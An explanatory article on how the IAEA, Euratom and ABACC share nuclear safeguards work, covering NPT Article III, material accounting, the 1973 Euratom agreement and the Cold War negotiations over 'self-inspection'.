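# Regional nuclear inspectorates and the IAEA: what Euratom and ABACC replace, and whether AI monitoring could follow them

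## What a state owes the IAEA, and what a regional inspectorate can take over

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear material stays out of weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, applies them almost everywhere. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency carried out nearly 3,000 in-field verifications in 191 states in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

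Most countries deal with the IAEA on their own, but two groups of states have a shared inspectorate between themselves and the IAEA. Six western European states founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) by treaty in 1957. Under the treaty, the European Commission checks that nuclear material in the member states is used as its holders declared. Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons are parties to a single safeguards agreement with the IAEA, concluded in 1973. Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991 to verify that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. The two states and ABACC signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA that year.

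How much of the IAEA's job these bodies take over depends on what the job is, and that starts with a treaty.

### The duty in Article III

Other inspectors were checking nuclear facilities before the IAEA existed. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, trace the practice to the late 1940s, when the United Nations failed to agree on international control of atomic energy. Countries that exported reactors and fuel made their customers promise peaceful use, and some sent their own inspectors to check. Once the IAEA had a safeguards system, these exporters began to hand the inspections over to it. Euratom's treaty took effect in January 1958, ten years before the treaty that made IAEA safeguards a general duty.

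That treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in force since 1970. It divides its parties into five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article III, paragraph 1 requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, under an agreement with the IAEA, on all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory or under its control anywhere. Paragraph 4 allows states to conclude the agreement "either individually or together with other States" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

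Those last words give regional bodies a narrow legal opening. They determine who may sign on the states' side, but the other party is always the IAEA. Two neighbours that inspected each other to a higher standard than the IAEA has ever achieved would still be in breach if they never signed an agreement with it. Paragraph 4 mentions only states, but a practice has developed of having the regional inspectorate sign too, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary now describes agreements with groups of states "in some cases together with a regional authority". The IAEA's founding statute helps, because it lets the agency apply safeguards to a bilateral or multilateral arrangement when the parties ask.

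### How a comprehensive safeguards agreement works

Article III calls for a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all of a state's peaceful nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The model for this agreement is INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971 and which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

The state sets up a system of accounting and control and divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones drawn so that all nuclear material entering, leaving or staying in them can be measured. It gives the IAEA design information on each facility and an initial report on all its nuclear material. The report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA uses it to build its own inventory for the country, which it then keeps current.

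After that, facilities keep accounting and operating records, which the state must preserve for at least five years. The state sends the IAEA inventory change reports, which list what came in and what went out, within 30 days of the end of each month in which nuclear material moved. It also sends a material balance report within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. If the state suspects a loss above an agreed limit, it must send a special report without delay.

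IAEA inspectors then check the reports against the records and the records against the material. They may make their own measurements, obtain duplicate samples, watch the operator calibrate instruments, and use cameras and seals. On routine visits they may go only to agreed "strategic points", mostly with a day's or a week's notice, though the model agreement allows some unannounced visits. If the information the state provides is inadequate, the IAEA may seek a special inspection at other places, which requires the state's agreement or, in an urgent case, a demand from the Board.

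The model also limits how many inspector-days the IAEA can spend at a facility each year. The limit for a reactor is one sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days. For a plant that handles plutonium, it is 30 × √E days, where E is the inventory or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater, with a minimum of 450 days. A plant with 400 kg of plutonium could therefore get up to 30 × 20 = 600 inspector-days. The share of this limit that the IAEA uses depends partly on the quality of the state's own accounting system, including how independent facility operators are from the people who keep the national accounts.

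Much of the argument about regional inspectorates comes from a tension between two provisions of the model agreement. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make "full use" of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication of its work. Paragraph 7 requires the IAEA to verify that system's findings, including through "independent measurements and observations". A group of states that has paid for a good inspectorate can fairly cite paragraph 31 when it asks for fewer IAEA visits, but the IAEA has an equally fair reply in paragraph 7. The agreement gives no formula for dividing the work between the IAEA and the inspectorate.

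### One material balance

The core of the accounting is a subtraction. Take a plant that holds 100 kg of plutonium at one stocktaking, then receives 40 kg and ships 38 kg before the next. The books should show:

100 + 40 − 38 = 102 kg

At the second stocktaking the staff measure 101.5 kg. The difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory is the material unaccounted for:

102 − 101.5 = 0.5 kg

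The IAEA measures such gaps against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so the plant's gap of half a kilogram is one sixteenth of a significant quantity.

That is only partly reassuring. Plutonium sticks in pipes and no instrument is exact, so the balance at a plant that processes powders and liquids is hardly ever zero, and the model requires the IAEA to give limits of accuracy with every figure for material unaccounted for. A gap of 0.5 kg is ordinary if the measurement errors in this balance have a combined standard deviation of 0.4 kg. If the standard deviation is 0.1 kg, the gap is five times the expected error and somebody has to explain it, even though it is small compared with 8 kg. The size of the plant also matters,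 because the same proportional gap at a plant with sixteen times as much material would leave a full significant quantity unaccounted for.

A dishonest operator can also hide a removal by falsifying the records. Suppose the operator removes 3 kg and reports shipments of 41 kg when the true figure is 38 kg. The expected stock is now 99 kg, the measured stock is 98.5 kg, and the gap is still 0.5 kg. The IAEA glossary lists overstated shipments among the standard ways to conceal a diversion. An inspector can catch this by measuring the shipment, or by comparing the shipper's figure with the receiving plant's record, provided the two plants have not agreed to report the same false figure. The inspector has to be outside the operator's control, and much of the dispute over regional inspectorates is about how independent the inspector needs to be.

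The stated objective of safeguards also requires detection to be *timely*. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, and plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months. An annual stocktaking is too infrequent to detect either in time, so inspectors also make interim visits.

### Correct and complete

The checks in the plant example test only whether a declaration is correct. It is much harder to test whether a declaration is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. If the same state had a second plant that it never declared, the first plant's books would still balance.

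The IAEA has always had the legal duty to check whether a state has declared all its nuclear material, since a comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities, declared or not. In practice, its inspectors concentrated on declared material at declared sites until the early 1990s, when undeclared nuclear work came to light in several states with comprehensive agreements, most notably Iraq. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993, and its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

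An Additional Protocol is a further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. Much of what a state declares under it involves no nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research, the use of every building on a nuclear site, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and plans for the next ten years. It also covers uranium mines, which the older agreements leave out. A secret programme needs people, machines and ore, and the IAEA aims to detect some of these by finding mismatches between the declaration and what it knows from other sources.

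Inspectors can follow up a mismatch on the ground. They may visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. They may also ask to take environmental samples at any location they name in the country, such as swabs that can pick up traces of past nuclear work. The state can ask for "managed access" to guard commercial or sensitive information, and the IAEA may not use the Protocol to verify every declaration systematically. If the state cannot open a place the IAEA has picked for sampling, it must make every reasonable effort to meet the agency's request at a nearby location or by other means.

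What the IAEA can conclude about a state each year depends on whether the state has a Protocol in force. If both agreements are in force, the agency may draw the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Without a Protocol, the agency can at most draw a conclusion about declared material.

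According to IAEA figures for 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had a Protocol in force, and 75 of those received the broader conclusion. For another 61 the agency could vouch only for declared material, so having a Protocol in force does not guarantee the broader conclusion. The number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 a year later, with evaluations under way for 63 more, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It is disputed whether a regional or bilateral arrangement could serve the same purpose for states without a Protocol.

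### Three things a regional body might replace

A regional inspectorate could in principle take over reporting to the IAEA, part of the inspection work, or the finding. Under both the 1973 Euratom agreement and the Quadripartite Agreement, it does the reporting and may do part of the inspecting, but its finding cannot replace the IAEA's.

Reporting is the easiest task for a state to hand over to a regional inspectorate. Operators report to the regional body, which keeps the accounts and forwards the reports to the IAEA. The IAEA needs the same figures by the same deadlines whoever sends them, and in countries without a regional inspectorate, a national office usually sends them instead of the operators.

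Sharing the inspection effort is harder. The IAEA and its partners use cooperation protocols for this, which among other things coordinate the two sets of inspectors. The IAEA glossary lists such protocols with the Euratom states, with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC, and with Japan, which has no regional inspectorate, so a single state can have one too. The IAEA weighs six factors when it designs its approach to a country, including the technical capability of the state or regional accounting system.

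The IAEA may reduce its inspections for reasons other than a regional body taking over the work. The agency and the European Commission agreed on lighter "integrated safeguards" for the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) reports that Olli Heinonen, the agency's head of safeguards, said it could customise and reduce its inspections once it had enough confidence that a state's nuclear activities were purely peaceful. By his account, the reduction rested on the IAEA's own earlier conclusions about those states.

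The finding stays with the IAEA because the model agreement bases it on the agency's own verification. Under paragraph 90, the agency informs the state of the conclusions it has drawn from that verification. Under paragraph 19, the Board can act, and can take the matter to the UN Security Council, if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred. The test is what the IAEA itself could establish, so the Board doesn't need proof that material went to a bomb, and another inspectorate's assurance is not enough to meet the test.

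The IAEA applies this strictly. In the year covered by the European Union statement, it found nothing in Ukraine that raised a proliferation concern, and the Ukrainian authorities were cooperating. But it withheld the broader conclusion because wartime conditions outside Ukraine's control kept it from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared.

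## Rely on the regional inspector and check its findings: Euratom's case

Euratom's members accept that the finding is the IAEA's to make, but they dispute how much inspecting the agency has to do first. They argue that the European Commission's inspectors should do most of it, and that the IAEA should check whether they have done it properly.

The argument for relying on Euratom is that its inspectors are more independent than national officials, whom outsiders have good reason to doubt when they inspect their own country's plants. Euratom's inspectors come from many countries, work for the European Commission and apply Community law, so the government of the country they are visiting cannot tell them what to find. The Commission can also punish a company that breaks the rules, which the IAEA cannot do. If the IAEA then repeats the whole inspection, the plant loses more working time and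 has to show its processes to a second group of outsiders, and the repeat produces little new information.

### Who the inspectors work for

Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, sets out the legal side of this case in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). On her account, Euratom's founders had two practical reasons to want an inspectorate strict enough to work. The United States was the largest supplier of nuclear material in the 1950s, and it insisted that buyers keep its exports traceable and use them only for civilian purposes. Their system also looked like a way to stop West Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

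The Commission's safeguards powers are in Articles 77 to 85 of the Euratom Treaty, which the EU republished in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Under Article 77, the Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its holder has declared, and that members honour any safeguards commitments the Community has made to other countries or to international organisations. The Euratom Treaty therefore also requires the Commission to enforce the Community's agreement with the IAEA.

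The first duty does not require material to be used peacefully, because a declared use can be military. France has nuclear weapons, and Article 84 exempts material from safeguards while it is being specially processed for defence and when it is kept in a military establishment afterwards. In members without nuclear weapons, all nuclear material stays under Euratom safeguards. The Commission's inspectors also have access to French civilian plants, whereas the IAEA visits only some of them, under a voluntary agreement with France.

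A company that sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare the installation's basic technical characteristics to the Commission and keep operating records. It must also declare all flows of nuclear material every month and take stock of everything it holds once a year, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302*. The company sends these reports straight to the Commission. It must notify its own government of them, but Mildenstein stresses that the government has no right to intervene. If the company reprocesses spent fuel, the Commission must also approve the chemical techniques it uses, a licensing power that the IAEA does not have over operators anywhere.

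Under Article 81, the Commission consults a state once, before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, the inspector has access "at all times" to all places, data and people connected with the safeguarded material, as far as the job requires. The treaty does not require advance notice. State officials may accompany the inspector if they do not delay the work. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order to enforce it, and the President must rule within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek approval afterwards.

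The IAEA has much weaker rights in the same plants, set out in *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany…* (1973). The Community can reject any inspector the agency proposes, though the Board may intervene if repeated refusals hinder inspections. The model agreement's limits on notice and access also apply to routine visits.

In 2016 the Commission's more than 130 inspectors carried out 1,167 inspections. The Commission was monitoring around 700 installations and more than 1,500 small holders of nuclear material. The United Kingdom was still a member then, so the workload today is probably smaller. Most inspections are announced in advance, partly because diverting material from an installation such as a power reactor is technically hard. The Commission carried out 82 inspections with 48 hours' notice or less in 2020 and 62 in 2021, some at the IAEA's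 request and alongside its inspectors. Euratom's staff also review surveillance footage. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the Commission's own research service, reports that a new AI tool leaves them with 98% fewer recorded events to review by hand.

Mildenstein, who works for the body she is assessing, concludes that direct employment by Euratom guarantees inspectors the greatest possible independence. The treaty supports only the narrower claim that no member government hires or directs them. She also acknowledges that Euratom does not routinely use methods such as environmental analysis to look for undeclared activity, so the case for relying on it is limited to declared material.

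### Penalties

When a member state is at fault, the Commission can set it a deadline and then go directly to the Court of Justice, without the preliminary exchange that EU law normally requires. If a company is at fault, Article 83 allows the Commission to issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical assistance, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material.

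Mildenstein lists eight decisions under this article. In 1990 the Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German company, under administration. The other seven were warnings: four in Britain, two in Spain and one in France. The last warning went to the operator of Sellafield, the large British nuclear site, in 2006. Five of the eight decisions concerned Britain or France, where the IAEA had no duty to inspect all civilian material because both are nuclear-weapon states.

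The IAEA's enforcement measures apply to governments. Its Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, cut off the agency's assistance, and call for the return of material and equipment. The agency can also suspend a member's rights and privileges. These measures are far too severe for a fuel plant with careless bookkeeping, but Euratom can handle such cases with a warning.

It is much less clear that Article 83 would deter a government that had decided to build a bomb. Such a government would hardly mind a warning to one of its companies. If a company were put under administration, the government and the Commission would choose the administrator together. An appeal also suspends any sanction unless the Court orders otherwise.

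### The 2025 rules

The treaty leaves the details of record-keeping to a regulation, which the Commission makes and the Council of member governments approves. The current one, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025), took effect on 6 July 2025 and replaced a 2005 regulation. In its announcement, the European Commission (2025) explained that a 2022 evaluation had found that the old rules were successful but had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear sector had changed.

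Reporting duties now depend more on how useful the material and the installation would be for non-peaceful purposes, which reduces the burden on holders of small amounts. Operators of certain complex installations must plan for safeguards at the design stage. New templates cover deep geological repositories and the plants that will seal spent fuel into containers. Operators must also submit their reports electronically.

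The change is gradual. According to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a page from VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator, the new questionnaires on installations began to apply on 16 December 2025. Operators use the 2005 formats for inventory and material balance reports until 16 October 2028, when the new formats begin to apply.

Member governments can influence the rules that every inspector works under, though they cannot tell an inspector what to do at a particular plant. Pacheco (2024) reported for Euronews that EU ambassadors mainly discussed the level of inspections before agreeing on the changes in June 2024. A paragraph in the final regulation's preamble confines inspections to the treaty's safeguards objectives.

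### What a second inspection would add

The claim that a second full inspection adds little is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose an operator has falsified a record, and a thorough inspection has a 90% chance of finding it. Euratom inspects, and the IAEA then repeats the work independently. The chance that at least one of them finds the false record is:

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99

The second inspection roughly doubled the cost and raised the chance of detection by nine percentage points. The IAEA could almost certainly do more good by using those inspector-days at a plant that nobody else has checked.

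This assumes that Euratom's inspectors do their work properly and report what they find. Suppose there is only an even chance of that. Euratom's inspection alone then has a 45% chance of exposing the false record, and adding the IAEA's gives:

1 − 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.945

Now the second inspection adds nearly 50 percentage points. The IAEA's gain from repeating the work depends almost entirely on how far it can trust the first inspection. The European case is strong if the agency can find that out for much less than the cost of a second full inspection, and weak otherwise.

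The worry about trade secrets is real, but it lends less support to Euratom's case. Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs. The Community can require it to read sensitive design documents on Community premises, without taking copies to Vienna. A state or the Community can also ask for a separate material balance area around a commercially sensitive process step. But these protections come from the IAEA's model agreement, so a country with no regional inspectorate can have them too. Euratom's members needed another argument to justify fewer inspections, and they pointed to the inspectorate they already had.

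### What the members asked for

Euratom's inspectorate was already running when governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, and Euratom's members wanted to keep it. They proposed the wording that lets states conclude safeguards agreements together, as Mildenstein notes. Without that wording, each member would have had to deal with the IAEA separately, and Euratom would have had no obvious role.

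The states that were then Community members pressed the point again when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the preamble to the 1973 agreement, they declared that they wanted the treaty's Article III safeguards set out in a verification agreement between the Community, the states and the IAEA, on terms that left the rights and obligations of the states and the Community unaffected.

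The word "verification" mattered because, in the members' view, the Community already had safeguards and the IAEA would be verifying them. The Soviet Union had objected that the Community's safeguards amounted to self-inspection.

Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the agreement with the Community and the IAEA on 5 April 1973. It entered into force on 21 February 1977 and now covers all 26 EU members without nuclear weapons. When a country joins, the agreement takes effect there once the country has completed its own procedures and the Community has notified the IAEA that the Community is ready to apply its safeguards. Any earlier agreement between that country and the IAEA is suspended, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015) describes.

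The EU is still content with the arrangement. In its *Implementation Progress Report 2025* (2025), the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) credits the agreement with allowing effective and efficient safeguards in all member states.

### What the 1973 agreement gave them

The members got their joint agreement, with the Community as a full party, but it did not limit the IAEA to auditing Euratom's paperwork. Article 2 gives the agency the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use in these countries, and nothing in the agreement passes that obligation to the Community.

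Under Article 3, the Community applies its own safeguards and cooperates with the IAEA. The IAEA applies its safeguards in a way that lets it verify the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards". As under the model agreement, the IAEA must make independent measurements and observations as part of its verification, and must take "due account" of the effectiveness of the Community's system.

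Article 31 requires the IAEA to make "full use" of the Community's system of *safeguards*. A similar paragraph in the model agreement has the agency use a state's system of *accounting and control*. Because the Community's system includes inspectors as well as accounting, Euratom has a better argument for fewer IAEA visits than a national accounting office would have.

The IAEA can judge the quality of the system for itself. When it decides how often to inspect a plant, Article 81 requires it to consider, among other things, how promptly reports arrive and whether they match its own inspectors' findings. If Euratom's figures kept failing the IAEA's checks, the agency would have grounds under this article to inspect more often.

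### The Protocol

A Protocol, which is legally part of the agreement, sets out the division of labour in detail. Under Articles 6 to 8, operators report through the Community, which checks their figures before passing them to the IAEA. The Community and the IAEA jointly examine the design information on each plant.

Article 14 comes closest to what the Europeans wanted. IAEA inspections take place at the same time as Euratom's, and the agency must work by observing Euratom's inspectors whenever that achieves the purposes of its routine inspections. It may do more in two situations. The parties can list in advance the tasks that need something other than observation, and an inspector on site can act directly if this is essential and urgent, the need was unforeseeable, and the purpose of the visit can't be achieved any other way.

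The IAEA does not have to attend every Euratom inspection. Euratom tells it beforehand which items are due for inspection, so that the agency can use statistical sampling to decide which visits to join. Afterwards Euratom hands over its working papers for the inspections that IAEA staff attended, and inspection reports for the rest. The European case needs a way to check Euratom's work that takes the IAEA little effort, and this arrangement provides one. If Euratom's inspectors cannot tell far enough ahead which visits the IAEA will join, they have to do every one properly.

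This is in some tension with Article 3. An IAEA inspector who watches a Euratom colleague weigh a container has made an independent observation but hardly an independent measurement, because if someone has tampered with the scale, both inspectors will write down the same wrong weight. The agreement helps by allowing the IAEA to watch the calibration of instruments, obtain duplicate samples and arrange to bring its own equipment, but it does not settle who decides when watching is enough. If they disagreed, the parties would have to consult, then perhaps go to the IAEA's Board or to arbitration. According to Mildenstein, nobody has ever taken a safeguards dispute with the agency to arbitration.

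### The ceiling on IAEA inspections

The 1973 agreement adopts the model agreement's yearly limits on routine inspection. Article 80 has separate formulas for reactors and for plants that handle plutonium. The formula that applies to a typical fuel factory allows one third of an inspector-year, plus 0.4 inspector-days for each effective kilogram of the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater. An inspector-year is 300 inspector-days, and an inspector-day is one inspector on site for up to eight hours.

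The effective kilogram is a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Take a factory that handles 500 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4%:

500,000 × 0.04² = 800 effective kilograms

100 + 0.4 × 800 = 420 inspector-days

That is enough for one IAEA inspector to be at the factory every day of the year, with 55 days left for a second. Because the formula squares the enrichment, a small change in enrichment has a large effect on the limit. At 3%, the same tonnage comes to 450 effective kilograms, and the limit falls to 280 days.

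The IAEA cannot routinely use all 420 days. The agreement requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards, and Article 11 of the Protocol requires it to take account of Euratom's own inspection effort. The two bodies then agree on a written estimate for each plant, which under Article 13 becomes the actual maximum in normal operation. If they settled on 60 IAEA days for the fuel factory, to take an invented figure, that would be the working limit, although the outer limit would still be 420.

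The lower limit on IAEA inspections applies only while the Community meets certain conditions. It must keep its information about the plants and about its own safeguards valid, continue to submit reports, follow the arrangements for coordinating inspections, and carry out its agreed inspection effort at the plant. If the IAEA thinks the Community has stopped meeting any of these conditions, a joint Liaison Committee must meet as soon as possible and may propose a new estimate. The agency can still take urgent action in the meantime.

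The Protocol saved less work than its drafters had hoped. At plants with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did so that it could follow the Euratom inspectors' work. Joint teams covered enrichment plants and plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Mildenstein describes the result as systematic duplication and unnecessary cost. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to replace both arrangements with a new partnership.

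## Let the IAEA see for itself: the self-inspection objection and the 1992 settlement

IAEA inspectors accompanied Euratom's inspectors because much of the world had refused since the 1960s to rely on Euratom's own findings about its members' plants. The Soviet Union suspected that allies would inspect each other leniently. The IAEA needed evidence it could defend before its whole membership, and Japan questioned why Europeans should get easier terms than anyone else.

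### Allies inspecting allies

The Soviet Union opposed Euratom from the start. In March 1957, nine days before the six founders signed their treaty, the Soviet Foreign Ministry declared that West Germany would use Euratom to get materials for its own atomic weapons. Roland Timerbaev, who later helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards article for the Soviet side, recounts this in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999).

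Euratom's founders gave others reason to suspect them, because they wanted to keep inspection among themselves, partly to avoid industrial espionage. In 1964 a senior French atomic energy official told his American counterpart that the French opposed IAEA safeguards because an inspector could come from "any country, like Russia". The United States went along with this for years. In 1958 it agreed to supply Euratom with enriched uranium without involving the IAEA. Its first draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in August 1965, referred to IAEA safeguards or an equivalent, by which the United States meant Euratom's.

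When American negotiators discussed equivalent safeguards in November 1966, the Soviet representative called the idea an attempt to let West Germany and the other Euratom countries monitor themselves. West Germany would not have been inspecting its own reactors, because Euratom's inspectors worked for the Commission, but the Commission belonged to a group of Western allies. If one of its inspectors had found plutonium missing from a West German plant, the Soviet Union would have had to rely on West Germany's partners to report it.

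Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, made the same complaint to Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, in June 1967. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1967), he opposed "family control" and thought nobody could combine control by a bloc with international control. He said there could be several layers of control if people wished, but the Soviet Union was interested in only one. He objected to Euratom's inspections replacing the IAEA's, but he did not ask Euratom to stop inspecting and said little against its inspections as an addition.

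American officials had a related worry that did not depend on distrusting West Germany. Rusk said in a television interview that he had no doubt Euratom's safeguards worked, but that the difficulty was convincing 120 other countries, some of which might want to form small "families" and inspect themselves too. Another official, Spurgeon Keeny, foresaw a "Sovatom" and an "Arabatom". An American paper for the allies, published by the National Security Archive, warned that other countries would not accept IAEA safeguards if Euratom's members insisted that only they could inspect themselves. This seems to me a better argument than the Soviet one, because it holds even if Euratom's inspectors are completely trustworthy.

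Rusk answered the Soviet charge by telling Gromyko that the Soviet Union might be underestimating how strongly some Euratom members, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, opposed another nuclear power in Europe. Soviet officials partly agreed. According to Timerbaev, they counted on France, Belgium and the Netherlands to want control over West Germany's nuclear work. But a neighbour that fears a German bomb has reason to look for one and may still have no reason to tell Moscow what it finds.

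West German diplomats argued that if Euratom's safeguards collapsed, France would be free of any inspection, because it had nuclear weapons and would have no obligations to the IAEA. The Soviet Union was in a weak position to complain about that, since Gromyko had refused Rusk's request to open Soviet civilian plants to the IAEA.

### The words in the treaty

In March 1967 Rusk proposed a compromise in which the IAEA would verify Euratom's safeguards instead of replacing them. In *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Adrian Fisher told him this was a mistake. Fisher preferred plain IAEA safeguards with a long transition. An American expert just back from West Germany had told him the Germans might accept such safeguards if the United States promised in writing to support them when they turned away Soviet inspectors. According to a draft letter to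 the president attached to the memorandum, the Soviet Union might reject Rusk's idea because it implied approval of Euratom.

The American proposal of 24 March gave Euratom and the IAEA three years to agree on how the IAEA would verify Euratom's work. If they failed, ordinary IAEA safeguards would apply. The West German government rejected the proposal, although Willy Brandt, its foreign minister, thought it acceptable. In April, Hughes (1967) reported in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary* that the Soviet Union insisted that the article mention only the IAEA.

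The negotiators based their solution on the IAEA statute's provision for bilateral and multilateral arrangements. Latin American countries had just used the same idea in their treaty on a nuclear-free zone. On a trip into the mountains above Lake Geneva, Timerbaev suggested to his American colleagues that states could negotiate with the IAEA either individually or together. The Soviet delegation included this in the draft it offered on 1 September 1967.

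Mildenstein credits Euratom's members with the wording, but a declassified American history of the talks, released by the U.S. Department of State, supports Timerbaev. According to that history, the Americans asked for a right to negotiate through Euratom, which its members wanted. Soviet diplomats ruled out the word "multilateral" and chose "individually or together with other states", which they thought Moscow would accept, and the members got the right in those words.

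They were not pleased with it at first. West Germany's ambassador to NATO argued that the phrase did not cover Euratom, because Euratom was a supranational body and not a group of states. Italy wanted the treaty to treat Euratom and the IAEA as equivalent. The Commission told member governments that the Community could negotiate with the IAEA but could not accept more verification than the United States did on the nuclear material it supplied. American officials saw virtually no chance of an agreement on that basis. They also could not get Euratom's name into the article. Alexei Roshchin, the chief Soviet negotiator in Geneva, warned that trying to would put the whole project in great danger.

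In October 1967 the American envoy to the Community tried to reassure the Commission. *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel* maintained that the Soviet draft would let the members negotiate collectively and would permit a satisfactory form of verification. The members then set out their own principles, listed in *Memorandum from Douglas Scott to Department of External Affairs*. The members would accept safeguards only through an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, based on the IAEA's verification of Euratom's safeguards, and the two organisations would work out what verification meant.

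The Soviet Union got most of what it wanted in the final article. The article made IAEA safeguards compulsory and did not mention Euratom. It gave countries 18 months from the start of negotiations to conclude their agreements, while the Americans had proposed a three-year transition. The Europeans could negotiate as a group, and they also got a paragraph in the preamble supporting the use of instruments at "certain strategic points", which West Germany had wanted as a way to reduce the number of inspectors.

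The article did not settle how much the IAEA would do for itself in Euratom's plants. Britain's ambassador to NATO had thought this vagueness might help, because the Soviet Union could tolerate interpretations it would never accept in writing. Because the question was still open, the IAEA and Euratom had to argue it again when they negotiated the 1973 agreement.

### Evidence of the IAEA's own

The IAEA objected because its conclusions have to satisfy governments that have no say in Euratom and no access to its files, not because of West Germany. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Board in June 1992 that he expected members to accept a genuine partnership with another inspectorate, but that anything "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners" would be unacceptable. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two of the agency's safeguards managers, quote the statement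 in *Safeguards in the European Union*, their account of the arrangements that followed.

The IAEA could gather its own evidence without repeating all of Euratom's work. David Fischer explained for the agency in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* (1973) how a small effort could be enough. Operators of plants that process nuclear material take samples all the time, and Euratom requires some of these to check the operator's figures. The IAEA then measures duplicates of some of Euratom's samples, which tests both the operator and Euratom. Fischer described the IAEA's work as a "thin" layer of sampling on top of Euratom's "fatter" one.

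Suppose Euratom takes 100 samples at a plant and reports false results for ten of them. The IAEA picks 20 of the 100 at random and measures duplicates accurately. The chance that it misses all ten false results is:

(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

So the IAEA has about a 90% chance of catching a false result with a fifth of the laboratory work. If only one result is false, the chance falls to 20%. A thin layer of checks can therefore expose an inspectorate that is routinely careless or dishonest, but it will probably miss a single lie. The IAEA has to sample more heavily where one item matters a great deal, as can happen with plutonium.

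Fischer attached two conditions: the selection must be purely random, and the IAEA must be able to verify how Euratom and the operator measure their samples. If Euratom could guess which samples the IAEA would choose, it could falsify the others without being caught.

Euratom replied that the IAEA could learn most of what it needed by watching inspectors who were already independent of the plant. The IAEA largely accepted this in the 1973 Protocol, which favoured observation.

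### Japan asks for the same terms

Japan's complaint was about fairness. Almost all of its nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards because of agreements with its suppliers, so it knew what the inspections involved. According to The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s papers* (2012), a report on declassified diplomatic documents, Japan argued in 1969 for equality with the countries that had nuclear weapons. The United States resisted strongly, and Japan then asked for the same treatment as Euratom.

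The Japanese government treated parity with Euratom almost as a condition of joining the treaty. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal paper from January 1975 available from the Wilson Center, describes the statement Japan issued when it signed in February 1970. Japan said that before ratifying, it would consider whether its agreement with the IAEA left it substantially worse off than other parties, especially the Euratom countries. Seven months after Euratom's members signed their agreement, Japan and the IAEA agreed in principle on the same inspection method and workload as Euratom's, on the understanding that Japan would put its national accounting system in order.

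The promise became Article 2 of a protocol in the IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which the two sides signed in March 1977. The IAEA must give Japan treatment "not less favourable" than it gives other states or a group of states. In return, Japan's system must reach and keep an equivalent level of "functional independence and technical effectiveness".

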